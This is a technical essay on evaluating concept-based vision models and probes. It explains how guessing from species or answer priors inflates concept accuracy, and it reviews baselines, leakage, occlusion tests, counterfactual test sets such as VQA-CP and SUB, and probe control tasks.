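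A model can beat each of these baselines without using the right evidence, by combining cues from the species, the other attributes and the background. A model that does use the right evidence can still score below the lookup baseline, because the lookup is given the true species name.

### The CUB models beside the lookup

The audit by Saralajew and colleagues contains the numbers for this comparison on CUB, although they don't present them as a comparison. They tested a standard concept bottleneck model, a concept embedding model and a third model constrained to keep species information out of its concept scores. The third model computes each score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, has separate features for each concept and never trains on the species names.

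Species-level and image-level labels agree 82 percent of the time. Saralajew and colleagues treat this as the score an observer would get on species-level labels by reporting the true image-level labels. It is also the score of the species lookup on image-level labels, because the lookup gives the usual value for each species, which is the species-level label.

| | On species-level labels | On image-level labels |
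|---|---|---|
| Always "absent" (own estimate) | about 80% | about 75% |
| Species lookup | 100% | about 82% |
| *Trained on species-level labels* | | |
| Standard bottleneck model | 94.8% | 81.1% |
| Concept embedding model | 94.9% | 81.2% |
| Constrained model | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| *Trained on image-level labels* | | |
| Standard bottleneck model | 84.1% | 80.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 84.1% | 79.8% |
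| Constrained model | 77.7% | 74.8% |

None of the models scores above the lookup in either column. The first two score about 95 percent on species-level labels, while an observer who followed the image-level labels would score 82 percent. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score this high only by predicting what is typical of the species even when the photograph doesn't show it. Some of the 18 percent disagreement between the two sets of labels comes from workers' mistakes, so a careful observer might score somewhat above 82 percent.

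The standard model could get almost exactly the score it does by guessing the species, sometimes wrongly, and giving that species' list of concepts. It names the right species for 72.6 percent of photographs. If it gave the correct list for those, and for the rest gave the list of a wrong species that matches the right one on 81 percent of the concepts, it would score 94.8 percent (own calculation). A match of 81 percent is plausible because two species picked at random should already agree on roughly 70 percent or more of the 112 concepts, and a model mostly confuses species that look alike.

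The concept embedding model's answers also resemble standard lists of a species' traits. On average, its 112 yes-or-no answers for a photograph differ from the closest species list on only 3.9 concepts. The workers' labels for a photograph differ from the list for its own species on about 20 (own calculation). For about 30 percent of photographs, the list closest to the model's answers belongs to a species other than the one pictured, as would be expected if the model sometimes misidentified the species and gave the wrong list.

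On image-level labels, accuracy and AUC rank the models in opposite orders. The standard model is 80.2 percent accurate with an AUC of 0.64, and the concept embedding model is 79.8 percent accurate with an AUC of 0.67. The constrained model has the highest AUC, 0.70, but its accuracy is 74.8 percent, about what a model would get by always answering "absent". Its scores order the photographs best, but that advantage is lost when a threshold turns the scores into answers.

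Even an AUC of 0.70 does not prove that a model detects the concepts in the image. The lookup's yes-or-no answers, pooled over all concepts, would have an AUC of about 0.73 on image-level labels (own calculation from the estimated base rates and the disagreements). The comparison is rough, because a model can also raise a pooled AUC by giving common concepts higher scores, and the published figures may be averages over concepts.

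### How species information gets into the scores

The workers' labels identify the species much less accurately than the models do. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to name the species from the 112 image-level labels alone, the best one correctly identified 37.5 percent of test photographs. Bottleneck models on CUB commonly exceed 70 percent. Part of the difference may be legitimate, because a model's score can record how strongly a beak curves, while a label records only whether it is curved.

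Graded scores can't be the whole explanation. Saralajew and colleagues trained the standard model on image-level labels and also reduced its scores to yes-or-no answers. A simple classifier still named the species correctly from these answers 52 percent of the time, so the predicted answers identify the species better than the workers' answers do. Looking up the answers by species would have this effect, because every crow would get the same answers, while the workers' labels vary from crow to crow. But a careful human observer would also be more consistent than a crowdworker, so label noise accounts for some of the difference.

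Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

where Cᵢ is the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it and Y is the final label. Inter-concept leakage occurs when Ĉᵢ contains more information about another concept Cⱼ than Cᵢ does.

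In the warbler data, there are 0.55 bits of uncertainty about whether a bird is a warbler, and knowing its black-eyes label removes about 0.005 of them (own calculation). If a model's black-eyes score removed 0.1 bits, nearly all of that reduction would come from something other than eye color. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) defines a separate score for each of the two kinds of leakage and reports both kinds in concept embedding models.

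Leaked information can also bypass the scores. A concept embedding model predicts the species from its concept vectors as well as its scores, so a user who reads only the scores misses part of what the prediction depends on. After training on image-level labels, the model that Saralajew and colleagues tested identified the right species in 67.5 percent of photographs, while a classifier that received only its concept scores did so in 52.2 percent.

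#### Smaller patches and training on the species

To find out where the species information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues trained versions of one model that differ in how much of the image each concept score can use. They used species-level labels and images 224 pixels wide, then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores alone.

| Area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Species named correctly |
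|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 0.93 | 72.1% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 0.83 | 42.8% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 0.80 | 32.0% |
| 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 0.74 | 15.9% |

Going from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowers concept accuracy by 5 points and species accuracy by 29 points. The scores then identify the species about as well as the workers' labels do. Most of the species information in the full-image model therefore seems to come from context beyond a small patch. However, as Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge, the full-image version uses a different network, so patch size may not explain the whole difference. Small patches also hide legitimate evidence, such as the shape of a wing.

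Training the model on species names as well as concepts adds more species information to its scores. When the 33-pixel model learned both together, the share of species that the classifier named from those scores rose from 43 to 55 percent. Concept accuracy fell from 90.4 to 70.6 percent, below the estimated 80 percent that a model would get by always answering "absent".

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) had already reported this for knee X-rays, in models with a single concept in the bottleneck. Models trained on the concept and the arthritis grade together had a typical error on the grade of between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept. Predictors given the true value of the same concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The single number in the bottleneck therefore carried information about the grade that the true value of the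 concept does not contain.

In unpublished experiments on CUB with image-level labels, joint training mainly changed the scores of concepts whose labels vary little, usually because the concepts are almost always absent. This is informal evidence that these concepts take on the extra information. The correlation between label variation and score change had the same sign in every training run, but its strength varied.

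A property of cross-entropy loss may explain this. Shifting a score's log odds by a small amount δ away from the best value raises the expected loss by about p(1 − p)δ²/2, where p is the true probability of the concept. That increase is about a fifth as large when p is 5 percent as when it is 50 percent. A model can output 0.02 for one species and 0.08 for another with little added loss, and concept accuracy doesn't change because both numbers are below 0.5. So species information is also easy to miss in the concepts for which the constant answer scores best.

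### Where in the image the evidence lies

The first attempts to trace concept predictions to parts of the image used saliency maps, which color each pixel by how strongly it affects an output. Margeloiu and colleagues made such maps for CUB models in 2021. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the legs. The maps had these problems even when the concept predictor was trained without the species names. Margeloiu and colleagues showed only a few examples, and they suspected that existing saliency methods might be unsuited to bottleneck models, so the maps don't settle whether the predictions relied on the right parts of the image.

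Later researchers replaced visual inspection with a score. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) checks, for every image that contains a concept, whether the region behind the prediction matches the body part marked in the dataset, then averages the results over all concepts. Saralajew and colleagues report that most concepts failed this check in standard bottleneck models with eight image networks. For such models, however, the region comes from an attribution method similar to a saliency map.

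The constrained model avoids this uncertainty because each of its scores comes from one known patch. Saralajew and colleagues counted a score as well placed if the center of its patch was within about 34 pixels of the marked part.

| Part that the concept describes | Well placed, species-level training | Well placed, image-level training |
|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
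| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A random point in the image would be that close to a given part about 7 percent of the time (own calculation). Compared with that rate, the evidence for leg concepts doesn't come from the legs under either kind of training, and the evidence for tail concepts comes from the tail hardly ever or no more often than chance.

After training on species-level labels, the model predicts body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head, which is the easiest part to tell species apart by. Since all photographs of a species have the same labels, a patch that identifies the species is enough to predict every label, including tail color. Image-level labels weaken the incentive to rely on the head, because two birds with the same head can have different belly labels. Restricting a model to small patches limits how much of the image it can use at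 once, but the labels still determine which patches are useful.

#### Hiding the part

Raman and colleagues argue that occlusion tests should separately mask the concept's own region and a region belonging to an unrelated concept, then compare how much each mask changes the concept score. If a predictor uses the right evidence, its score should change a lot under the first mask and barely under the second. Saralajew and colleagues report that on CUB, neither kind of mask changed the concept accuracy of two embedding-based models by more than 3.5 percentage points.

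In their own audit, blurring the right part lowered the concept embedding model's score by only 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part did. Blurring the right part also changed the predicted species in 19 percent of cases, so the model reacted to the missing evidence, but a user watching the concept scores would have seen almost no change.

A small change in probability can correspond to a large change in odds. When a score falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the odds fall about tenfold. A test on log odds might therefore show more sensitivity than the published averages do. That would matter to someone studying the network, but it wouldn't help a user who sees only the probability.

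The constrained model responded much more. Its scores run from −1 to 1, and blurring the right part lowered them by 0.437 on average, compared with 0.082 for a random patch. The drop was 0.755 when the right part was on the head and only 0.135 otherwise, which agrees with the localization results. The overall average alone looks like good evidence that the model uses the right parts, so an occlusion test averaged over all concepts can hide the same failure as an averaged accuracy.

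### When a correlated cue is good evidence

If the aim is to predict the label, it is reasonable for a model to infer eye color from the species, since ignoring useful evidence would make it less accurate. For an archive that wants the usual eye color for a million photographs of typical adult birds, it doesn't matter if the model ignores the eye itself. A lookup table attached to a species classifier would work equally well.

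Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage on different grounds. In practice, a list of concepts rarely contains everything that the final label depends on. A model that has to recognize reptiles but has no concept for scales must either perform badly or get the missing information through some other channel. The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

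where X is the image, C the true concepts and R the part of the model's representation that is left over after the concepts. Whatever the image adds to the concepts about the final label, R must contain it. The second condition, localization, requires the useful information about each concept to sit in the component that a user overwrites when correcting that concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga ran the test on a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. One model had 500 additional numbers with no assigned meaning in its bottleneck, and was trained to predict the species well when the true values replaced all its concept predictions. This leaky model named the species correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for a bottleneck model with very little leakage. Their concept AUCs were almost equal, at 0.937 and 0.939, and correcting concepts improved the leaky model too. Corrections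 had little effect on some leaky models trained without substituting the true values.

To check whether the leaky model used the concepts sensibly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared its five largest weights for each species with those of the low-leakage model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two training runs of the low-leakage model from different starting points. Without the additional term, only 2.0 matched.

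These results refute the general claim that leakage makes corrections useless. They also partly address the worry that a species predictor will respond wrongly to a corrected value, because this one received true values during training. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, and they count CUB among the datasets with incomplete concepts.

Researchers still disagree about whether a concept score describes the photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga uses "localization" to mean a place in the model's representation, so a black-legs score could satisfy both conditions and still come entirely from the bird's head. The concept AUCs don't rule this out, because the experiment used species-level labels, which a model could predict perfectly by identifying the species and looking up its concepts. Raman and colleagues think it is a mistake to see the use of correlated features as a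 benefit. They argue that a prediction based on such features no longer reflects whether the concept is present, so it can't explain the model's decision, and that it changes when irrelevant parts of the image change.

The objection matters most for unusual individuals. On image-level labels, the species lookup is wrong about 18 percent of the time. Apart from labeling errors, it fails when a bird differs from the rest of its species or its photograph hides the part. A user who already knows the species learns nothing from the model's answer unless the model can get such cases right. A change of surroundings poses a similar problem. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage may severely weaken corrections when test data differ from training data, and sets aside reliance on spurious cues as a problem of neural networks in general.

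Corrections are less likely to help when a person makes them than in an experiment. In an experiment with species-level labels, the "true" values that replace the model's predictions come from the species' list, so correcting many concepts almost identifies the species. A person looking at a black tern with white underparts would enter "white", a value that no black tern had in training, and this would push the prediction toward another bird. The problem would arise even without leakage, because it comes from the species-level labels.

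In the unpublished experiments with image-level labels, replacing every concept value in a jointly trained model with values based on the labels reduced its species accuracy from about 70 percent to about 15 percent. A model whose two stages were trained separately, with the second stage learning from the true labels, reached about 50 percent under the same replacement. To test whether corrections will help, evaluators should therefore use values that people assign from the individual photograph, including photographs of birds that are not typical of their species.

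## Test sets in which the usual answer is wrong

An evaluator can change the test images so that guessing scores badly, instead of correcting the score for guessing. The mildest change is to resample the images so that half show the concept. A stricter one is to reverse the frequencies, so that the common answer in training is rare in the test. The strictest is to use pairs of images that differ only in whether they show the concept.

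### Changing the share of black-eyed birds

Suppose a share t of the test photographs has the concept, and a predictor has recall r and false-positive rate f. Its expected accuracy is

tr + (1 − t)(1 − f).

Drawing photographs at random from each group changes t but not r or f. The table applies this to the three predictors from the earlier example of 1,000 birds. A always answers "black". B is right on 95 percent of black-eyed birds and 50 percent of the others, and C is right on about 84 percent of both.

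| Share of black-eyed birds in the test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 84% | 88% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% | 84% |
| 16% | 16% | 57% | 84% |

A's accuracy is always the share of black-eyed birds. C's accuracy does not move, because C is equally good at both answers.

When a test set has equal numbers of photographs with and without the concept, expected accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy, which an evaluator can compute without discarding any photographs. Balancing the 1,000 birds requires discarding 680 of the 840 with black eyes, which raises the standard error of C's score from 1.6 to about 2.1 percentage points. For a concept with a base rate of 5 percent, a balanced test set includes only a tenth of the photographs. Each concept also needs its own subset, since balancing eye color doesn't balance wing color. The main advantage of resampling is that readers can interpret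 plain accuracy without knowing the base rate.

Resampling the test set stops a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer, but not by guessing from the species. The black-eyed birds in the new test set still come mostly from species that usually have black eyes, so a species lookup keeps its recall and false-positive rate. To reduce the lookup to chance, an evaluator has to draw equal numbers of photographs with and without the concept from each species. A species with 27 black-eyed photographs and 3 others then contributes only 6. A species whose photographs all have the same label contributes none, so a dataset labeled by species would have no photographs left.

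Reversing the frequencies can make a model look worse than it is. B falls from 88 to 57 percent, but an earlier section showed that B and C could be the same model with different thresholds. B's threshold suits a dataset in which most birds have black eyes. The fall shows that B's answers depend on the old base rate, but its outputs could still contain information about eyes. AUC doesn't depend on the mix of photographs, so reporting it as well helps distinguish a threshold that suits the old base rate from outputs that contain no information about eyes.

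In a full reversal, the researcher also controls the training set, so that the frequencies in the test set are the opposite of those in training. This takes a lot of data and computation. To train on birds of which 84 percent have black eyes and test on birds of which 16 percent do, with the birds without black eyes split evenly between the two sets, a researcher would have to discard about 40 percent of CUB (own calculation). Another concept would need another split and a newly trained model.

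### How visual question answering dealt with guessing

Researchers have tried these remedies on a much larger scale in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs. The first version of the VQA dataset had 614,000 questions about 204,000 photographs, and many of the answers were easy to guess. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was correct for 41 percent of questions starting with "What sport is", and "2" for 39 percent of those starting with "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that started with "Do you see a" was correct 87 percent of the time. People had written the questions while looking at the photographs, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when the photograph showed one.

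Even if each answer had been equally common across the whole dataset, a model could still have guessed from the wording of the question, much as a concept predictor can guess from the species. The answer was "yes" for 98 percent of questions starting with "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69 percent of those starting with "Is the man standing".

Goyal and colleagues instead looked for a second photograph for each question. Workers saw the 24 photographs most similar to the original and chose one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the photographs has to give the same answer to both, so it gets at most one right. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, isn't perfectly balanced, because workers found no suitable partner for 22 percent of the questions. For example, none of the 24 photographs may show a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9 percent of questions,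 a new group of workers gave the second photograph the same answer as the first.

Models trained on the old dataset lost 6 to 7 percentage points of accuracy on the new one. MCB, the model that won a 2016 competition, fell from 60.4 to 54.2 percent overall and from 81.2 to 70.4 percent on yes-or-no questions. A model that saw only the questions fell from 48.2 to 41.4 percent. Guessing may not explain the whole drop for the models that used the photographs, because telling two similar photographs apart is also harder.

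A stricter score counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right. Another model scored 50.3 percent on single questions, but it got both answers right for only 13.5 percent of pairs and gave the same answer to both photographs for 59.9 percent of pairs. For a yes-or-no concept, a guesser who answers "present" with probability q gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25 percent. The constant predictor gets 0. Predictor C would get about 70 percent if its mistakes on the two images were independent.

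#### Different common answers in training and test

VQA v2 still had similar answer frequencies in its training and test sets, so a model could still gain some accuracy by guessing answers that were common in training. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged both versions of the dataset so that the frequencies differed. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. For color questions, "white" and "red" became common answers in training, while "black" became the most common in the test. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

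The table compares accuracy on the original splits and the new ones. Stacked Attention Networks was a widely used model at the time.

| | VQA v1 | VQA-CP v1 | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for each question type | 35.1% | 8.4% | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Model that sees only the question | 48.2% | 20.2% | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 55.9% | 26.9% | 52.0% | 25.0% |
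| MCB | 61.0% | 34.4% | 59.7% | 36.3% |

MCB scored 77.9 percent on the yes-or-no questions of VQA v2 but 41.0 percent on those of VQA-CP v2. A model that merely failed to understand the photographs should score about 50 percent, so the lower score suggests that MCB was relying on how often each answer appeared in training.

The drops overstate how much the models had been guessing, though. Since each group went into either the training set or the test set, a model might never have seen "black" as the answer to a certain type of color question during training. It had to apply what it had learned about the word from other questions, which is harder than adjusting to a new frequency. Each model was also retrained for each split, so the table doesn't show one trained model under two conditions.

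#### Methods tuned to the reversal

Researchers soon proposed many methods that scored better on VQA-CP, but some of the gains had little to do with looking at the photographs. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) examines two methods that train a model to rely on the regions of a photograph people consider important. These methods raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 40.1 percent to 48.2 and 49.1 percent. But accuracy also improved when the "important" regions were random and changed in every round of training, so a gain didn't require the right regions.

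Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that guessing could beat the published methods on some question types. Their guesser ignores the photograph and picks an answer at random, favoring answers that were rare in training for that type of question. On VQA-CP v2 it scored 83.3 percent on yes-or-no questions and 49.3 percent on number questions, compared with 72.8 and 31.1 percent for the best published methods they list. On questions held out from the training data, where the common answers were the same as in training, the guesser scored only 55.4 and 11.1 percent.

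Only 16 percent of the test birds have black eyes, so answering "not black" every time scores 84 percent.

Most of the published methods exploited the known difference between the training and test frequencies, some by design and some inadvertently. VQA-CP had no official validation set, so many researchers tuned their methods on the test set, which favored settings that happened to invert the training frequencies. They then checked performance under normal conditions by retraining the model on VQA v2, whose answers are more balanced. This hid how much accuracy the original model lost on questions with the training frequencies. Teney and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple training penalty. It raised accuracy on the reversed test from 38.8 to 55.4 percent but lowered it from 64.7 to 54.2 percent on held-out questions with the training frequencies. A copy retrained on VQA v2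 lost less than 3 points.

They advise testing the same trained model on both kinds of data and building future benchmarks with several degrees of change. For the birds, this would mean reporting accuracy at 84, 50 and 16 percent. Giving the same answer every time, whether "black" or "not black", does well at one end and badly at the other, whereas C does well at all three.

### Birds with one attribute replaced

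Real photographs rarely come in pairs that differ in a single concept, so newer tests use generated or edited images. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) contains 38,400 images of CUB species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. A predictor that guesses from the species will get the crown wrong.

When Bader and colleagues asked an image generator for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it produced an ordinary blue jay. They therefore generated the blue jay alongside a second image, later discarded, of a bird on which a yellow crown looks natural. Both images started from the same random noise, which the generator removed step by step. At each step, the researchers averaged the generator's predictions for the two images wherever those were similar, and they reduced this averaging toward the end so that the images could develop separately.

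For each combination of species and attribute, Bader and colleagues generated 500 images and used a vision-language model to select the 50 that showed the new attribute most clearly. Volunteers then checked samples, and the researchers dropped attributes that were clearly correct in fewer than 90 percent of the images checked. This left 33 species, 32 attributes and 768 combinations. Seventeen of the attributes are among the 112 concepts that bottleneck models usually learn on CUB.

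Each model gets two scores, one for detecting the new attribute and one for marking the replaced attribute as absent. We added the first two rows below.

| | Concept accuracy on CUB | New attribute detected | Replaced attribute marked absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "absent" | about 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Species lookup | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard bottleneck model, stages trained separately | 96.7% | 40.8% | 51.6% |
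| Standard bottleneck model, stages trained together | 96.9% | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| Bottleneck model with a separate network for each concept | 79.4% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Concept embedding model | 81.3% | 45.7% | 87.2% |
| Standard bottleneck model, separate stages, image-level labels | 85.3% | 32.8% | 73.6% |
| Volunteers | | 94.0% | 96.8% |

The two scores have to be read together, because the model with separate networks has a perfect score on the replaced attributes only because it almost always answers "absent". Its accuracy on CUB, 79.4 percent, is also close to the earlier estimate of about 80 percent for always giving that answer.

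The standard models trained on species-level labels have the highest accuracy on CUB, but they mark the replaced attribute as present more often than the new one. When the stages are trained separately, the rates are 48 percent for the replaced attribute and 41 percent for the new one. One would expect this from a model that often guesses from the species.

Bader and colleagues point out that no concept model detects the new attribute more than half the time, the rate a coin flip would achieve. That comparison is too harsh on the concept embedding model, which marks the replaced attribute as present in only 13 percent of images, while a coin flip would do so in half. The model's two scores average 66 percent, against 50 for a coin flip or a constant answer (own calculation), so its answers do depend on what the image shows. No other model in the table averages above 54 percent.

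Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar models, which measure how well an image matches a text. These models had to choose among all the options for an attribute, so random guessing would pick the new one 9.3 percent of the time. The best model picked the new one in 46.8 percent of images and the original one in about 22 percent. Volunteers picked the new one in 92.4 percent.

#### What generated images can get wrong

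The SUB images have unusual attributes and are also synthetic, so either difference from CUB could affect the results. As described earlier, networks tend to give the most common answers when inputs look unfamiliar. That could explain why the models trained on graded labels, which reflect how confident the annotators were, detected only 6 to 13 percent of the new attributes and correctly marked 92 to 94 percent of the replaced ones as absent. It doesn't explain why the standard models keep naming the replaced attribute. Scoring the same models on generated images of ordinary blue jays would help separate the two effects.

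Some of the images also changed more than intended. Volunteers could recognize the original species more than half the time for 27 of the 33 birds, but more than 90 percent of the time for only 10. If a generated bird no longer looks like its species, the test can't show whether a model guesses from the species. The new attributes are clearly visible, though, as the volunteers' scores show.

Editing can also leave traces such as blurred edges or odd textures. If every edited training image has the unusual answer, a model can learn to detect the editing instead of the concept. Using edited images only for testing avoids this, although the traces may still affect the model's output. One way to check is to make an edit of similar size that leaves the concept unchanged and see whether the concept score stays about the same.

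### Edited images in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of this kind mostly examine general vision-language models, which some researchers use to label concepts for bottleneck models. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on altered images of familiar animals, logos, flags and game boards, such as a bird with a third leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models answered every question about 66 unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their counts were correct 17 percent of the time on average, and about 76 percent of their answers were the usual one. For three-legged birds, accuracy was 1 percent. Covering the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so recognizing the scene caused some of the errors.

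Counting is difficult in itself, especially when there are many objects, such as pieces on a chessboard, so *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) kept most counts small. It used 554 pairs of images, each made up of an ordinary image and a copy that differed only in the number of one part. It tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. On average, the models were right on 91.6 percent of the ordinary images and 49.5 percent of the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent. The models gave the usual count for 39.1 percent of the altered images and another wrong count for 11.4 percent. If they had simply been bad at counting, their errors would have been spread over more numbers.

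A test with only ordinary images would have ranked these models misleadingly. Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images, at 96.9 percent, but got only 47.5 percent of the altered images right, while Gemma-4-31B, a model with publicly available weights, got 64.6 percent of them right. The models answered without extended reasoning. Turning on extended reasoning for four of the models with public weights raised their accuracy on altered images by about 4 points on average. Warning the models that some images had been altered helped about as much.

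The models gave the usual count more often when a part had been removed (64 to 67 percent of cases) than when parts had been added (22 to 36 percent). An evaluator who only adds parts would therefore underestimate how often a model guesses.

Alzahrani and colleagues left out yes-or-no questions because vision-language models tend to answer "yes". Most concept predictors can only answer yes or no, so testing them requires both images of each pair. A model that always answers "yes" then gets exactly one of the two right.

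Most users will never photograph a rabbit with four ears, but a model that gets one wrong by guessing the usual answer would also make errors on a real animal that has lost a leg or a bird with unusual plumage. Users most need the model to rely on the image in those cases.

### Synthetic datasets with adjustable frequencies

An evaluator who draws every image with a program doesn't have to edit anything. *Measuring What Matters* provides a program that draws cartoon robots of two invented types, Glorps and Drents. Nine body parts, such as knees, antennae and a round head, can each be present or absent. Feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat, and hands come in six. The evaluator decides which parts determine the robot's type, how sharp the images are and how many labels are missing.

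The evaluator can also set how often each of the 7,680 possible robots appears, making a concept as rare or as common as needed. The frequencies can be chosen so that the other parts contain no information about the concept and guessing from them is useless. Since the program specifies every part of every robot, it could also draw the same robot twice with only one part changed, producing an exact pair without traces of editing.

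The paper's main experiment uses a separate setting that controls how common each foot shape is in the training data. Six of the ten shapes appear in training, two at 30 percent each and four at 10 percent each, while all ten are equally common in the test. This tests a model on unfamiliar versions of a concept. It doesn't reverse the concept's base rate, because half of the robots in both sets have pointy feet (own calculation). One bottleneck model had a concept for each of the six familiar shapes. Even after every concept value had been corrected, it identified the type of only 77 percent of robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92 percent of robots with familiar feet. None of its six foot concepts applied to the unfamiliar feet, so correcting them gave the model no information about whether those feet were pointy.

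The robots could also be used to test directly for guessing. At the low resolution used in the experiment, the models detected knees no better than chance. If a researcher gave knees to 84 percent of the training robots, a model that can't detect knees would probably learn to answer "knees" every time. It would then score 84, 50 and 16 percent on test sets in which 84, 50 and 16 percent of the robots have knees. At a higher resolution, a model that had learned to detect knees should score about the same on all three.

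Results on robots may not carry over to photographs. The benchmark's developers describe it as a way to diagnose models rather than rank them, and warn that accuracy on such simple tasks may be higher than on real data. A model must also be trained on the robots before it can be tested on them, so the benchmark can't show whether an existing bird model guesses. SUB can test a model already trained on CUB, but its images are less precisely controlled.

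## Concepts read from a model's internal activations

The models tested so far give each concept as an output. Researchers also look for concepts inside other models, either with a probe or by describing the inputs that activate a single neuron. Guessing can raise the scores in both cases. Probe results are also harder to interpret because the probe itself may learn the concept instead of finding it in the model.

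### What the constant predictor shows about a probe

The first test of a probe is whether it does better than the constant predictor. If it does no better on any measure, there is no sign that it found anything.

The comparison can depend on the measure, as it did for the fraud concepts. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), probes used the activations of five versions of a vision-language model to predict the answer, A to D, to a multiple-choice question about an image. In all five, the probe was more than 25 percentage points more accurate on the real letters than on random ones. In three, however, the probe was so overconfident when wrong that its log loss was higher than the entropy of the letter frequencies. Always predicting those frequencies would have given a lower log loss.

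### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may beat the constant predictor because of what it learned in its own training, even if the model hasn't learned the concept. Suppose a probe is trained to predict from a language model's activations whether a word is a noun. If the activations only identify the word, a flexible probe can learn from its training examples which words are usually nouns, much as the species lookup learns which birds usually have black eyes. Its accuracy then shows only that the model represents which word it is, not that it represents whether the word is a noun.

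Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For their control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags, and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If "dog" drew "adverb", it was an adverb in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these tags from English, so the probe had to memorize them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined

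selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Memorization helps only with words that occur in the training text, so the highest possible control accuracy is the share of test words that also occur there, plus the share that don't but are guessed correctly.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
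| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learns arbitrary tags nearly as well, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by switching off random units during training, did not help, and selectivity fell slightly to 4.1. On a harder task, finding the word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one large hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0 percent) than on the real one (92.3 percent).

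Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent on a version of the network whose upper layers had random weights. But its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the version with random weights. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe relied much more on recognizing individual words in the version with random weights.

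#### Why selectivity needs the constant predictor beside it

A probe can have high selectivity and still do worse than always guessing the most common answer. Suppose a probe for black eyes, trained with class weights, scores 80 percent on the real labels and 50 percent on random ones. Its selectivity is the difference, 30 points, but always answering "black" scores 84 percent. Without class weights, a probe that can't memorize the random labels will always answer "black" on them and score about 84 percent, so its selectivity can't exceed 16 points. A selectivity of 15 points would therefore be excellent for this concept but poor for one with a base rate of 50 percent.

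For birds, the natural control task would assign each species a random value, with "black" drawn 84 percent of the time. Species-level labels likewise give every bird of a species the same value. A linear probe on several hundred activations has more adjustable weights than CUB has species, so it could probably learn many of these random assignments too. Low selectivity would then mean that the probe could have reached its score just by recognizing species.

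Another solution is to test the probe on items it could not have memorized. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, replaces the control task with a split in which no word appears in both the probe's training and test sets. The equivalent for birds would be to hold out whole species. The probe then can't recall a memorized answer for a test species, but it may still guess correctly if that species resembles a relative in the training set with the same eye color.

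#### Objections to control tasks

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but criticizes the control task for being unlike language. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal solution is therefore to memorize the tag of every known word and guess the most frequent tag for the rest. This means the task only measures how well a probe memorizes words, and a probe could do that well without relying on memorization in the real task.

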